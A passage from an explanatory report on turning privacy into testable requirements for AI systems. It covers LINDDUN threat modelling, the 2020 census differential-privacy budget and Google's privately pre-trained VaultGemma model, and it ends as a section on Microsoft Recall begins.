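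| Non-compliance | The hospital keeps logs for longer than their purpose justifies | Set an automatic deletion date |

Non-repudiation is a threat here because being unable to deny having asked the question can harm the patient, even though security engineers usually want proof of who did what. The CSIRO catalogue's "ethical black box" would create this threat by design.

The last step is to choose mitigations and write them as requirements. For data disclosure, the hospital might write: "In 1,000 test questions, the program sends the supplier nothing beyond the medicines list, allergies and discharge instructions." A script can check that. But the program no longer sends the diagnosis, and ibuprofen can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. So the pharmacists have to repeat their utility test on the reduced data, and the team may have to put kidney function back. The team would not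 have found this problem using LINDDUN's seven categories, because they all concern privacy.

*The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) says that LINDDUN and several alternatives concentrate on the problem, which leaves the choice of mitigation comparatively open. The paper also calls the first five threats "hard" and the rest "soft". The soft threats concern transparency, people's control over their data and legal compliance. The hospital can test for many hard threats by attacking the system, but to check for a soft threat such as patients not understanding the notice, it would have to ask them.

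The original method also predates generative AI. An ordinary data-flow diagram shows a language model as another program, although the model may have memorised personal data from its training. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* extends the method to such risks. The work also grows quickly, since eight flows and seven threat types already give 56 combinations to consider.

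### From legal duties to requirements

For the non-compliance row, the team has to translate law into requirements a developer can implement. *A Taxonomy for Mining and Classifying Privacy Requirements in Issue Reports* (Sangaroonsilp, Dam and colleagues, 2021) does this for parts of the GDPR and for ISO/IEC 29100, a privacy standard. For each of 212 statements, three coders identified the action required, who is affected and what the result should be. They rewrote the answers as a verb with its objects and ended up with 71 types of requirement.

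The GDPR's rules on erasure alone produced six requirements. For example, a system must let people erase their data, erase it when they withdraw consent, and erase it once it is no longer needed for the specified purpose. Each of these can fail separately, so a single requirement to "support deletion" would hide most of the work. Sangaroonsilp and colleagues sorted 1,374 privacy-related reports from the developers of Google Chrome and the teaching platform Moodle, and found that letting people erase their data was a leading concern.

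The 71 types still lack numbers. For example, someone can test "Erase the data when it is no longer necessary" only after setting a time limit, such as 90 days for chat logs.

*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) proposes combining two existing methods, PerSpecML and AMDiRE, to keep such decisions traceable. PerSpecML is a guide to 60 concerns that arise in machine-learning projects, grouped under system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. AMDiRE organises the resulting documents into a context specification (why the system is needed), a requirements specification (what it must do) and a system specification (how it does it), and specifies who is responsible for each and when they approve it. The hospital could then trace the 90 days to the legal duty behind them and to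 the person who approved them.

It is a short vision paper with no evaluation. The worked example, a platform that screens job applications, contains no privacy requirement, which is odd for a system that reads CVs. One of its sample entries, "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements", is no easier to test than Australia's voluntary principles.

### PrivacyAkinator

These methods all assume that the analyst knows what to look for. In *PrivacyAkinator*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2026) watched 12 novices, 11 of them students, use the Privacy Risk Assessment Methodology (PRAM) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. PRAM has four worksheets, which cover objectives, system design, risk scores and controls. The team chose it partly because it is lighter than LINDDUN. Each participant assessed one real product, such as a Zoom feature that showed meeting hosts which attendees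 had switched to another window.

Participants found describing the system hardest. They focused on how the product collects data and rushed through storage and sharing. Some left out consent or deletion, but immediately saw its importance when a researcher mentioned it. The scores were also unreliable. For the same scenario, one participant scored the loss of autonomy from surveillance at 7 and another at 26. In another scenario, the scores ranged from 152 to 739, and participants could not tell which risks needed action because PRAM sets no thresholds.

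PrivacyAkinator replaces the system-design worksheet with up to 25 multiple-choice questions. The developer describes the product in a sentence, and a language model expands it into functional requirements that the developer can edit. Some questions, such as whether the company shares the data with anyone, then add a step to a diagram. Others, such as how long the company stores the data, fill in a detail of an existing step.

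The tool uses about 7,000 news articles about privacy to decide what to ask next. Li and colleagues reasoned that a design decision is more likely to reach the news if getting it wrong has serious consequences. They used a language model to extract design decisions from the articles, and the tool prioritizes those that often appear with decisions the developer has already made. At the end, it fills in the PRAM worksheet and suggests possible problems. For the Zoom feature, it warned that keeping attention scores for 30 days might be longer than necessary.

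In the main study, 24 new participants, most of them beginners in privacy, used both methods in random order.

| Average | PRAM worksheet | PrivacyAkinator |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 35.8 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Design decisions recorded | 12.9 | 28.9 |
| Share of the key decisions covered | 42.6% | 89.3% |

The paper's headline figure of "47% more key decisions" is a difference in percentage points. Coverage rose from 42.6% to 89.3%, so it more than doubled. Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration.

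The time saving is probably real, but the coverage figures need more care because the researchers counted everything in the finished worksheet, including text the tool had written. A developer who clicked through the options would get credit for decisions the language model had raised and worded. One participant described the effect as "kind of shut off the thinking part of your brain".

Eleven students trained in privacy research brainstormed the list of key decisions, which two graduate researchers then ranked. In a separate test on 30 real products, the tool covered 94% of the listed decisions, against 44–55% for three general language models. But each model had to produce 20 questions from one prompt, without seeing any answers, and all three are now old. The 30 products came from news reports and published privacy incidents, so the tool's news collection may well have included some of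 them.

Li and colleagues distinguish finding a decision from making it well. The tool can get a developer to write "30 days" and can query the number, but it cannot establish whether 30 is right. It also does not measure utility, so the worksheet would not show whether a shorter period makes the feature worse.

### Two numbers for the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau had to set the utility target and privacy budget for the 2020 census in public. The census is one of the few large projects for which both numbers, and how they were chosen, are on record, although it is not an AI system.

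Federal law forbids the US Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies an individual's answers. The Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021) explains that an attacker can combine many published tables to work out the individual records behind them, much as a player fills in a Sudoku, and then match those records to commercial databases. From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau guarded against this by swapping the records of similar households in nearby areas, and it kept the details secret. For 2020 it switched to differential privacy. Its TopDown Algorithm adds random noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block, then adjusts them to make them whole, non-negative and consistent with one another. The Bureau kept each state's total population exact but added noise to every population count below state level.

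The first large file was for redistricting, the redrawing of electoral districts after each census. After consulting users and the Department of Justice, the Bureau set the accuracy target given in its newsletter *Meeting Redistricting Data Requirements*. In any area with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of its true census value at least 95% of the time.

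The Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* (2021) explains each part of this requirement. Most redistricting happens in places of 2,500 people or fewer. A place of 2,500 with four or five districts has roughly 500 to 625 people in each. The Bureau chose the largest group because the Voting Rights Act protects a minority's opportunity to elect its preferred candidates where the group is large enough to form a district. Since the new districts did not exist yet, the Bureau tested on areas of similar size, such as block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks).

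Even so, the same newsletter misstates the limit of 5 percentage points as a count "less than 5% different" from the earlier count. In its example, a block group has 10,000 people and the largest group numbers 4,475. A limit of 5 percentage points allows an error of about 500 people, while a limit of 5% of the largest group's count allows about 224.

Tuning took more than 600 test runs, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The Bureau had deliberately kept the privacy-loss budget low in earlier test releases. It raised the budget for the April 2021 release and announced that this version fully met the accuracy target. It then raised the budget again, and announced the final total of 19.61 on 9 June (Census Bureau, 2021).

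| | Earlier tests | April 2021 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε for data on people | 4.0 | 10.3 | 17.14 |
| ε for data on housing | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.47 |
| Total ε | 4.5 | 12.2 | 19.61 |
| Largest ratio for one person's record, e^ε | 55 | about 30,000 | about 28 million |
| Smallest block groups that passed the public check | – | 550–599 people | 450–499 people |

So the accuracy target does not explain the final number. The Bureau made the last increase in response to other complaints, about counts for towns and tribal areas, race and ethnicity statistics, and housing occupancy rates. It also fixed some of these problems by changing the algorithm. It refused a request for nearly perfect block-level data, which it said would make any working protection impossible.

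The last row of the table comes from a check that outsiders could largely repeat. Wright and Irimata (2021), in *Empirical Study of Two Aspects of the Topdown Algorithm Output for Redistricting*, ran the final settings on data from the 2010 census and compared the results with the counts that the Bureau had published after that census. If a group numbers C(g) out of C people, the error is

DR = | C₂₀₁₀(g)/C₂₀₁₀ − C_TDA(g)/C_TDA |

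where TDA marks the new algorithm's counts. In one Alabama block group, the published figures had 455 white non-Hispanic residents out of 500, or 91.0%. The algorithm gave 480 out of 514, or 93.4%, so the error was 2.4 points and the area passed.

By this check, the April version just missed the target for block groups of 500 people. This does not contradict the Bureau's announcement, because the check used the published 2010 counts, which contain errors from swapping, while the Bureau had tuned the algorithm against the confidential originals. Only people who worked for the Bureau could therefore check the real criterion.

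The target does not limit errors in the counts of smaller groups. In the same data, the Alabama block group had 11 Asian residents in the published counts and none in the algorithm's. In Loving County, Texas, which had 82 people, the largest group's share was off by 4.9 points, just inside the limit, while the number of Hispanic adults fell from 14 to 3. Swapping may account for some of these differences. Loving County is far below the 500-person minimum, but the target would not have protected its Hispanic count at any size unless Hispanic residents were the largest group.

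### Objections from both sides

In June 2021 the demographer Steven Ruggles, a long-standing critic of the Bureau's plan, said the final budget was too weak to be worthwhile. In an Associated Press story on WCNC, he said the inventors of differential privacy regard such a high ε as "pointless". That is his account of their view, but the mathematics gives it some support. At ε = 17.14, the guarantee allows an attacker who starts from even odds to become practically certain about a person. The budget of 19.61 covers only the redistricting file, and the Bureau chose separate settings for the more detailed file it published in 2023.

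The guarantee describes the worst case, though. The Bureau divided the privacy-loss budget among many tables and geographic levels, and a real attacker would find it hard to use all of them together against one person. Measuring how much protection remains requires attack tests.

Alabama objected that the data would be too inaccurate and sued to keep the method out of the redistricting file. Later that month, a panel of judges declined to block it. In the Bureau's own comparison, noise in the April version changed a county's population by 5 people on average, while ordinary counting errors in 2010 left an average uncertainty of 960. For a single block, the figures were 3 people and 6. These averages do not answer every complaint, since the council of a town with 500 residents cares about its own count. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024)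 later tested the effect on state legislative districts. Analysts who ignored the noise could reach wrong conclusions, but small changes to their methods were enough for them to draw balanced districts.

### Three ways to write the pair

People who work on privacy disagree about how it relates to utility, and the disagreement affects what they write in a requirement.

The Census Bureau described a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Its *2010 Demonstration Data Products* (2019) describes a range of possible privacy budgets, from "perfect privacy/low accuracy" at ε = 0 to "perfect accuracy/low privacy" at ε = infinity. The task is then to find the best point in between, and the Bureau's acting director defended the final settings as "the best balance".

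Others treat privacy as a limit that is set first, and engineers then compete on how much utility they can achieve within it. Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and six co-signatories take this view in *An American privacy emergency*, a 2026 blog post. They call differential privacy the best known way to get "the most data utility for any given level of privacy". Google took this approach with VaultGemma, a language model trained to a privacy budget fixed in advance.

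Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, rejects the idea that privacy and utility can gain only at each other's expense. "Full functionality", one of the seven principles of Cavoukian's Privacy by Design framework, calls for a "positive-sum" result that serves all legitimate interests. On this view, an apparent conflict usually means that the designers have not looked hard enough for a design that serves both. Sangaroonsilp and colleagues note that critics often find the framework too broad and vague to implement.

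Here is the same census requirement in each form, with the Bureau's early value of ε = 4 as an example.

| View | Wording | If the test results are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | "Choose the ε at which further accuracy in the largest group's share no longer justifies the added risk to respondents. Record the reasons." | The committee picks another ε |
| Fixed privacy limit | "Keep ε at or below 4. Within that limit, make the largest group's share as accurate as possible." | The Bureau publishes less accurate data, or less data |
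| Full functionality | "Keep ε at or below 4 and the largest group's share within 5 points, 95% of the time, in areas of 500 or more." | The engineers redesign the system |

The trade-off wording cannot serve as a verification gate by itself, because a committee can justify almost any ε. The fixed limit sets a threshold for privacy, but a useless release would still pass, so the requirement also needs a minimum for utility. Full functionality produces the strictest requirement of the three, but it may be impossible to meet, because provably no algorithm can achieve some combinations of ε, accuracy and number of published tables.

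Cavoukian's view nevertheless describes part of what happened. The Bureau held the budget roughly constant through its early tests to see what better algorithms achieved, and accuracy improved substantially without reducing privacy. By the time of the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, the team considered accuracy to be under the direct control of the budget and the other settings. From then on, improving accuracy mostly meant giving up some privacy. It seems sensible for other projects to look first for improvements that don't require this trade-off, and then debate how much privacy to give up for accuracy.

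In the tuning phase, the Bureau fixed a minimum for utility and raised the privacy budget as far as needed to meet it. None of the three wordings describes this approach. A requirement written that way sets no upper limit on the privacy budget.

### Who should choose ε

A committee of the Bureau's senior career executives chose the budget. They knew the system well and published its settings and code, which nobody could have done for swapping. But most of the outside advice they received favoured accuracy. The announcement of the final settings lists five groups of concerns from data users, and all five led to changes in favour of accuracy. Mapmakers and tribal governments can see errors in their own figures, but respondents are unlikely to write in about a slightly higher risk of exposure that is invisible to them.

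Leaving the choice to differential privacy specialists would not settle it. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of them for *We Need a Standard*. The specialists agreed that an organisation should disclose ε, δ and the privacy unit, but agreed much less on the normal range for some of these settings.

An elected government has a fair claim to decide how much risk respondents should bear for better statistics, because that is a question of values. Finding the method that gives the most accuracy at that risk is a technical question. The Data Foundation, a US policy organisation, makes a similar distinction and warns that technical work can involve unnoticed policy choices, and that a policy can require more than any method can achieve. A legislature or minister could state the tolerable risk in ordinary terms, such as how confident an attacker may become about one household, and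 statisticians could turn that into a privacy budget.

The US government has since banned adding noise to the Bureau's official statistics, under the Department of Commerce order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on 4 June 2026. The Bureau must instead publish coarser figures, through rounding, grouping or ranges, and may withhold figures as a last resort. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters find these methods more transparent and easier to understand, which is reasonable given how hard ε is to explain. But a table with no randomness has no finite ε, so the order removes the privacy budget as well as the noise.

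Dwork and the co-signatories show how grouped figures can fail. Suppose a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide individual firms, the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two firms each: 38 employees in the north town, 32 in the south town, and 42 in the two breweries. It also publishes a total of 50 for the two publicly owned firms, which are the northern brewery and the southern bottler. Add the totals for breweries and public firms, subtract the southern town, and what is left is twice the northern brewery: 42 + 50 − 32 = 60. So the northern brewery has 30 employees, and the other three firms follow by subtraction. (The set-up is theirs; the numbers here are invented.)

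The Bureau can prevent this by publishing fewer totals, but that makes the data less useful. APDU, an association of data users, reports in its guide *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that by August 2026 the order had indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly household survey. The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in the 2030 census. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026), which introduces an October 2026 panel at Harvard, lists the privacy rules among several proposed changes to that census.

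## Training a language model to a privacy limit: VaultGemma

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau set a minimum accuracy and raised the privacy budget until the figures met it. Google worked in the opposite order on VaultGemma, a language model it released in September 2025 with about 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its researchers fixed the privacy budget at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, then looked for the training settings that would give the best model within that limit.

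The case covers design, implementation and some verification. Privacy here means a limit on how much one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) can influence the finished model. The team measured utility by training loss (how badly a model predicts text) while choosing the settings, and by scores on standard question sets after training. Google's own researchers checked both privacy and utility, though anyone can download the model and rerun the question sets.

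A common shortcut is to apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training on a company's own data. The VaultGemma Team (2025) argues in *VaultGemma* that this can create a false sense of security. The model may have memorised someone's phone number from the web during pre-training, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase it. VaultGemma's guarantee therefore covers pre-training from the first update.

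### DP-SGD, one update at a time

In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient for each sequence in a batch. The gradient is a list of the parameter changes that would make that sequence easier to predict. The program averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step in that direction. A sequence that puts Ann's name next to a rare diagnosis may have an unusually large gradient, because the model predicted it badly. The model may memorise the diagnosis after only a few updates on that sequence.

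DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, limits that influence. Each update goes as follows:

1. The program includes each of the N sequences in the batch with the same small probability q, so the expected batch size is B = qN.
2. It computes the gradient gᵢ of each sequence separately. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
3. It adds up these clipped gradients.
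4. It adds noise to the sum, drawing a separate random number for each parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by B, multiplies it by the learning rate η and subtracts it from the parameters θ.

As a formula, with z standing for the random numbers before scaling:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + σC·z ],  z ~ N(0, I)

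If a model has two parameters and C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Blanking out any one sequence can then change the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size.

Each update releases more information about the same data, so the privacy loss accumulates. Adding up the worst cases over 100,000 updates would give a very large ε. A program called a privacy accountant calculates a much lower total from σ, q and the number of updates, partly because any one sequence is missing from most batches. The developers can also choose ε and δ first and use the accountant to find the smallest σ that meets them.

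Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, object that the usual privacy accounting analyses the noisy sum, but most programs then divide that sum by a batch size. If adding Ann's record changes the divisor, it also changes the spread of the noise very slightly, and a model with many parameters gives an attacker many samples for measuring that spread. They tested four implementations on small data sets and found more leakage than the standard analysis allows. VaultGemma was not among the four, and the objection probably doesn't apply to it. Its privacy accounting compares the real data with a copy in which one sequence is blank, so both have the same number of sequences and the same expected batch size.

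### Why private training favours small models and huge batches

Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to predict how well a large model will perform before training it. The usual laws assume no added noise. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a version for private training. They trained BERT-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, with 18 levels of noise and a noiseless baseline. They then fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of updates and the noise-batch ratio.

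The noise-batch ratio is σ/B, the noise that remains in each parameter after the program divides by the batch size. For a given number of updates, σ mostly determines the privacy, but σ/B is a better guide to how well the model will learn. VaultGemma had σ = 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, so its ratio was about 1.2 millionths of C.

The program adds this small amount of noise to every parameter. Over a billion parameters, the noise in one update has a total length of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × √10⁹, or 0.04C. The average of the clipped gradients can never be longer than C and is usually much shorter, since the gradients of different sequences point in different directions. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, the noise would be about 19C long, far longer than the average gradient. A model with four times as many parameters would get noise twice as long, while the limit on the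 gradient would still be C.

In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) find the same effect within each layer of a network. As a layer gets wider, the noise grows with the square root of the width, but the clipped gradient doesn't. Lowering the learning rate doesn't fix this, because it shrinks the useful part of the update along with the noise. They propose tuning the learning rate on a small model whose clipping and noise are set to match the large model's signal-to-noise ratio. This worked in their tests on fairly small networks, including GPT-2.

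Larger batches require more computation. The standard estimate of the arithmetic operations in a training run is 6·M·B·S·T, where M is the number of parameters, B the batch size, S the sequence length and T the number of updates. For a fixed amount of computation, a larger batch therefore requires a smaller model, shorter sequences or fewer updates. McKenna and colleagues found that much of the reduction should be in model size. With 10²² operations, the best private model has around 100 million parameters, compared with around 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per parameter, whereas developers without a privacy limit often use about 20.

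More computation also stops helping beyond some point, which is unusual in this field. The table shows the best result the fitted function predicts at that point for different numbers of people, each contributing one sequence. The entries are e^loss, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| People in the data | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
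|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,450 | 770 | 270 | 103 |
| 1 million | 360 | 101 | 37 | 17 |
| 10 million | 42 | 17 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 million | 9.6 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 1 billion | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Over much of the table, increasing the number of people tenfold has about the same effect as increasing ε sixteenfold. For example, 10 million people at ε = 64 and 100 million at ε = 4 both give 5.3. A developer can therefore give each person much stronger protection without losing utility by collecting data from many more people, but this is hard to reconcile with a requirement for data minimisation.

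These predictions come from one family of models and one data set. McKenna and colleagues also found that, at a fixed noise-batch ratio, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss when the noise was high, which they could not fully explain. Their method assumes that batch size affects the loss mainly through this ratio, so it is probably better for choosing between settings than for predicting exact losses for a very different model.

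### The settings that followed from ε = 2

Google's team adapted the method before using it. For each combination of model size and noise-batch ratio, the team ran seven training runs with different learning rates, fitted a parabola to the losses and chose the learning rate at its lowest point. It then used runs of five different lengths to extrapolate the loss with the curve L = E + A/T^α, where E is the loss that would remain however long training lasted.

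The final run had 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before every update, so each update had room for 524,288 sequences. The random batch size varied by about 700 around its average of 517,989, so a batch almost never exceeded that capacity, and padding filled the remaining space, roughly 1%.

The team also cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens to free computation for large batches, which helped utility. But the sequence is also the privacy unit, so shortening it reduced the amount of text that the guarantee covers.

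In total, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens. The data set, which Google had assembled for its earlier Gemma 2 models, holds 13 trillion, so each sequence came up about four times on average. By the standard estimate, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with no privacy limit could have spent the same computation on a model of roughly 50 billion parameters. (Many developers train smaller models for longer than that rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.)

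The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This may be the project's most useful result for a team that has to fix privacy as a requirement, because the team can estimate the loss at ε = 2, and compare it with the loss at ε = 1 or ε = 8, before the full training run. But the VaultGemma Team doesn't explain why it chose 2. It also seems to have chosen the size of 1 billion parameters in advance. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, the announcement on Google's research blog, write that they used the scaling laws to determine how much computation a model of that size needed and how to divide it.

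### What the model can do

The VaultGemma Team compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Question set | Random guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
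| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next sentence) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team concludes that private training now gives about the utility of ordinary models from five years earlier. That is a fair summary, and perhaps a little kind. VaultGemma is barely above guessing on the harder science questions, and always answering "yes" would score about 62% on BoolQ. It beats GPT-2 on three of the six sets they share. (GPT-2's score on ARC-Challenge is higher than Gemma 3's, which is odd enough to suspect a mistake.)

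The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates somewhat how much private training reduces performance, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) adds the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the comparison, which shares VaultGemma's data but has twice as many parameters. The researchers gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Another language model then split the text into claims and checked each one against the real article.

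| Share of claims that were correct | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI | 43% | 49% | 52% | 28% |
| Articles on science | 40% | 50% | 50% | 39% |

The science articles all date from after 2020, so GPT-2 cannot have trained on them, while VaultGemma probably did. Even so, the two models did about equally well on them. VaultGemma did clearly better on the AI articles, most of which are about things that did not exist when GPT-2 was trained, so VaultGemma had learned some recent facts.

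Ramesh and colleagues then tested how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it under DP-SGD. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated some more often than others. Without noise, a pre-trained version learned facts that appeared once in each pass over the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. That threshold can't apply directly to VaultGemma, which learned a lot at ε = 2 from far more data, but one would expect DP-SGD to make rare facts harder to learn. It can't distinguish a rare private fact from a rare useful one, so the protection that stops a model from learning Ann's diagnosis from one sequence also stops it from learning about a rare drug interaction from one sequence.

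A hospital could tolerate a model that omitted such facts, but the private models in these experiments tended to produce false claims instead. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately fine-tuned models spread their predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. They also found that a lower loss did not reliably mean greater factual accuracy. This matters for VaultGemma because its designers optimised loss as their measure of utility.

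### Testing for memorisation

The VaultGemma Team also checked whether the model repeats its training text. It took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. The team counted a sample as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if the continuation differed by no more than 10%. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some samples, though newer models reproduced fewer. VaultGemma reproduced none, although it used the older recipe from Gemma 2.

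This is good evidence that DP-SGD worked as intended. With no hits in a million samples, the true rate is probably below 3 in a million, if the samples represent the data. However, the data set has nearly 13 billion sequences, so even at that rate the model could have memorised up to about 38,000 of them. The test also detects only near-copies, so it would miss a model that paraphrased Ann's diagnosis.

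The samples came from across the whole data set. A harder test would focus on documents that appear several times, since repetition makes memorisation more likely and weakens the formal guarantee. Google writes in the model card that the result "strongly validates" the training method, which is reasonable for verbatim copying. But no test on the finished model can confirm that ε is 2. That figure depends on how the training program sampled, clipped and added noise, so an outsider would have to check the program and the record of the run.

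### One sequence, one document, one person

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than one document. Google mixed its sources in different proportions, and the program could pick the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Each copy counts as a separate privacy unit under the guarantee.

The effect of seven copies follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let D₀ be the full data and D₇ the same data with all seven copies blanked out. Blanking out one copy at a time, and applying the definition's inequality at each step, gives

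Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(7ε) · Pr[M(D₇) ∈ S] + δ·(1 + e^ε + … + e^(6ε))

So the new ε is 7 × 2 = 14. For δ, the allowance for failure, the usual textbook rule replaces each of the seven terms in the bracket with the largest, e¹². This gives 7 × e¹² × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is about a million times the δ for a single copy. Adding the terms exactly gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The next table applies the textbook rule to different numbers of sequences. The third column gives the upper limit on the chance that an attacker who starts from even odds correctly guesses whether the text was in the data. The last column gives the limit for an attacker who has one guess at a random ten-digit phone number that appears only in those sequences. If the sequences were not in the data, the chance of guessing the number would be 1 in 10 billion.

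| Sequences | ε and δ | Limit on guessing whether the text was in the data | Limit on guessing the phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 88% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 1 in 140 million |
| 3 | 6 and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.8% | 1 in 17 million |
| 7 | 14 and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | over 99.999% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 13 | 26 and more than 1 | none | none |

At ε = 14, the guarantee offers no useful protection against an attacker who wants to know whether a document was in the training data, but it offers some against one who wants to extract a secret that is hard to guess. Which attack matters more depends on the document.

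At 13 or more sequences, δ exceeds 1 even with exact addition, so it no longer sets a meaningful limit on a probability. Thirteen sequences hold about 13,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 English words. Anyone who has kept a blog for a year may well have written more than that. If the program picked their pages seven times, two sequences' worth of writing would be enough to reach 13. A short document can also be split across two sequences, which doubles the count for each copy.

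These are worst-case limits, and the real risk is almost certainly much smaller. Privacy accounting that treated all seven copies as one unit from the start would probably also give an ε below 14. Still, a person with a lot of text online cannot assume that Google's advertised ε ≤ 2 applies to them.

Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. Users want this for public facts, but it is a privacy failure when the information comes from a leaked medical file copied onto dozens of websites, and a smaller ε per sequence would be a clumsy way to fix it. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user as a whole wherever the data clearly map to users.

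Web text has no such map, because nobody recorded which pages came from the same person. Even with one, a limit per author would not protect Ann from what other people write about her. A hospital's records all have patient numbers, so it could combine all of one patient's text into a single gradient before clipping. The guarantee would then cover that patient's whole contribution, but the number of privacy units would fall to the number of patients. With 100,000 patients and ε = 4, the scaling laws predict that a model trained from scratch would still be choosing among 770 words. That is useless for writing a discharge letter, so the hospital would have to start from an existing model.

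Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page promotes the model for that purpose, calling it "adaptable for sensitive workflows" and saying it "helps ensure privacy compliance". The privacy guarantee covers only Google's pre-training data. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on patient records without DP-SGD, the model can memorise those records as any other model can. The guarantee also does not protect what patients type into the finished chatbot, or give the hospital a legal basis for using their records.

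### Larger models since VaultGemma

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a language model larger than VaultGemma with fully private pre-training. In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pre-training, and their results suggest that its gap in factual accuracy is substantial. McKenna and colleagues' estimates help explain why progress is slow. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally would take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and around 10²³ operations. At ε = 2, a much larger model would need data from even more people, or much of its size would bring little benefit.

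Work on larger models has concentrated on fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software library behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has used the library internally to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. At a conference in June 2026, Google presented a way for companies to do the same with Gemma models. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) describe this method as protecting a specific fine-tuning data set from extraction. The talk compared memorisation with and without the protection.

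Ramesh and colleagues privately fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on new Wikipedia articles and found no significant damage to its older knowledge, but the model had difficulty learning anything new. On the AI articles, 32.9% of the original model's claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning reached only 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Human graders also found more unsupported claims from the private model at ε = 16 than from the ordinarily fine-tuned one. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens, so a limit that covered whole documents or people would have required more noise.

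## Redesigning a product after a privacy failure: Microsoft Recall

Google could state VaultGemma's privacy limit as a number, but Microsoft had no such number for Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds and makes them searchable. Recall is meant to remember one person's activity in detail, so limiting how much it records about that person would defeat its purpose. Its privacy depends instead on who else can access the record.

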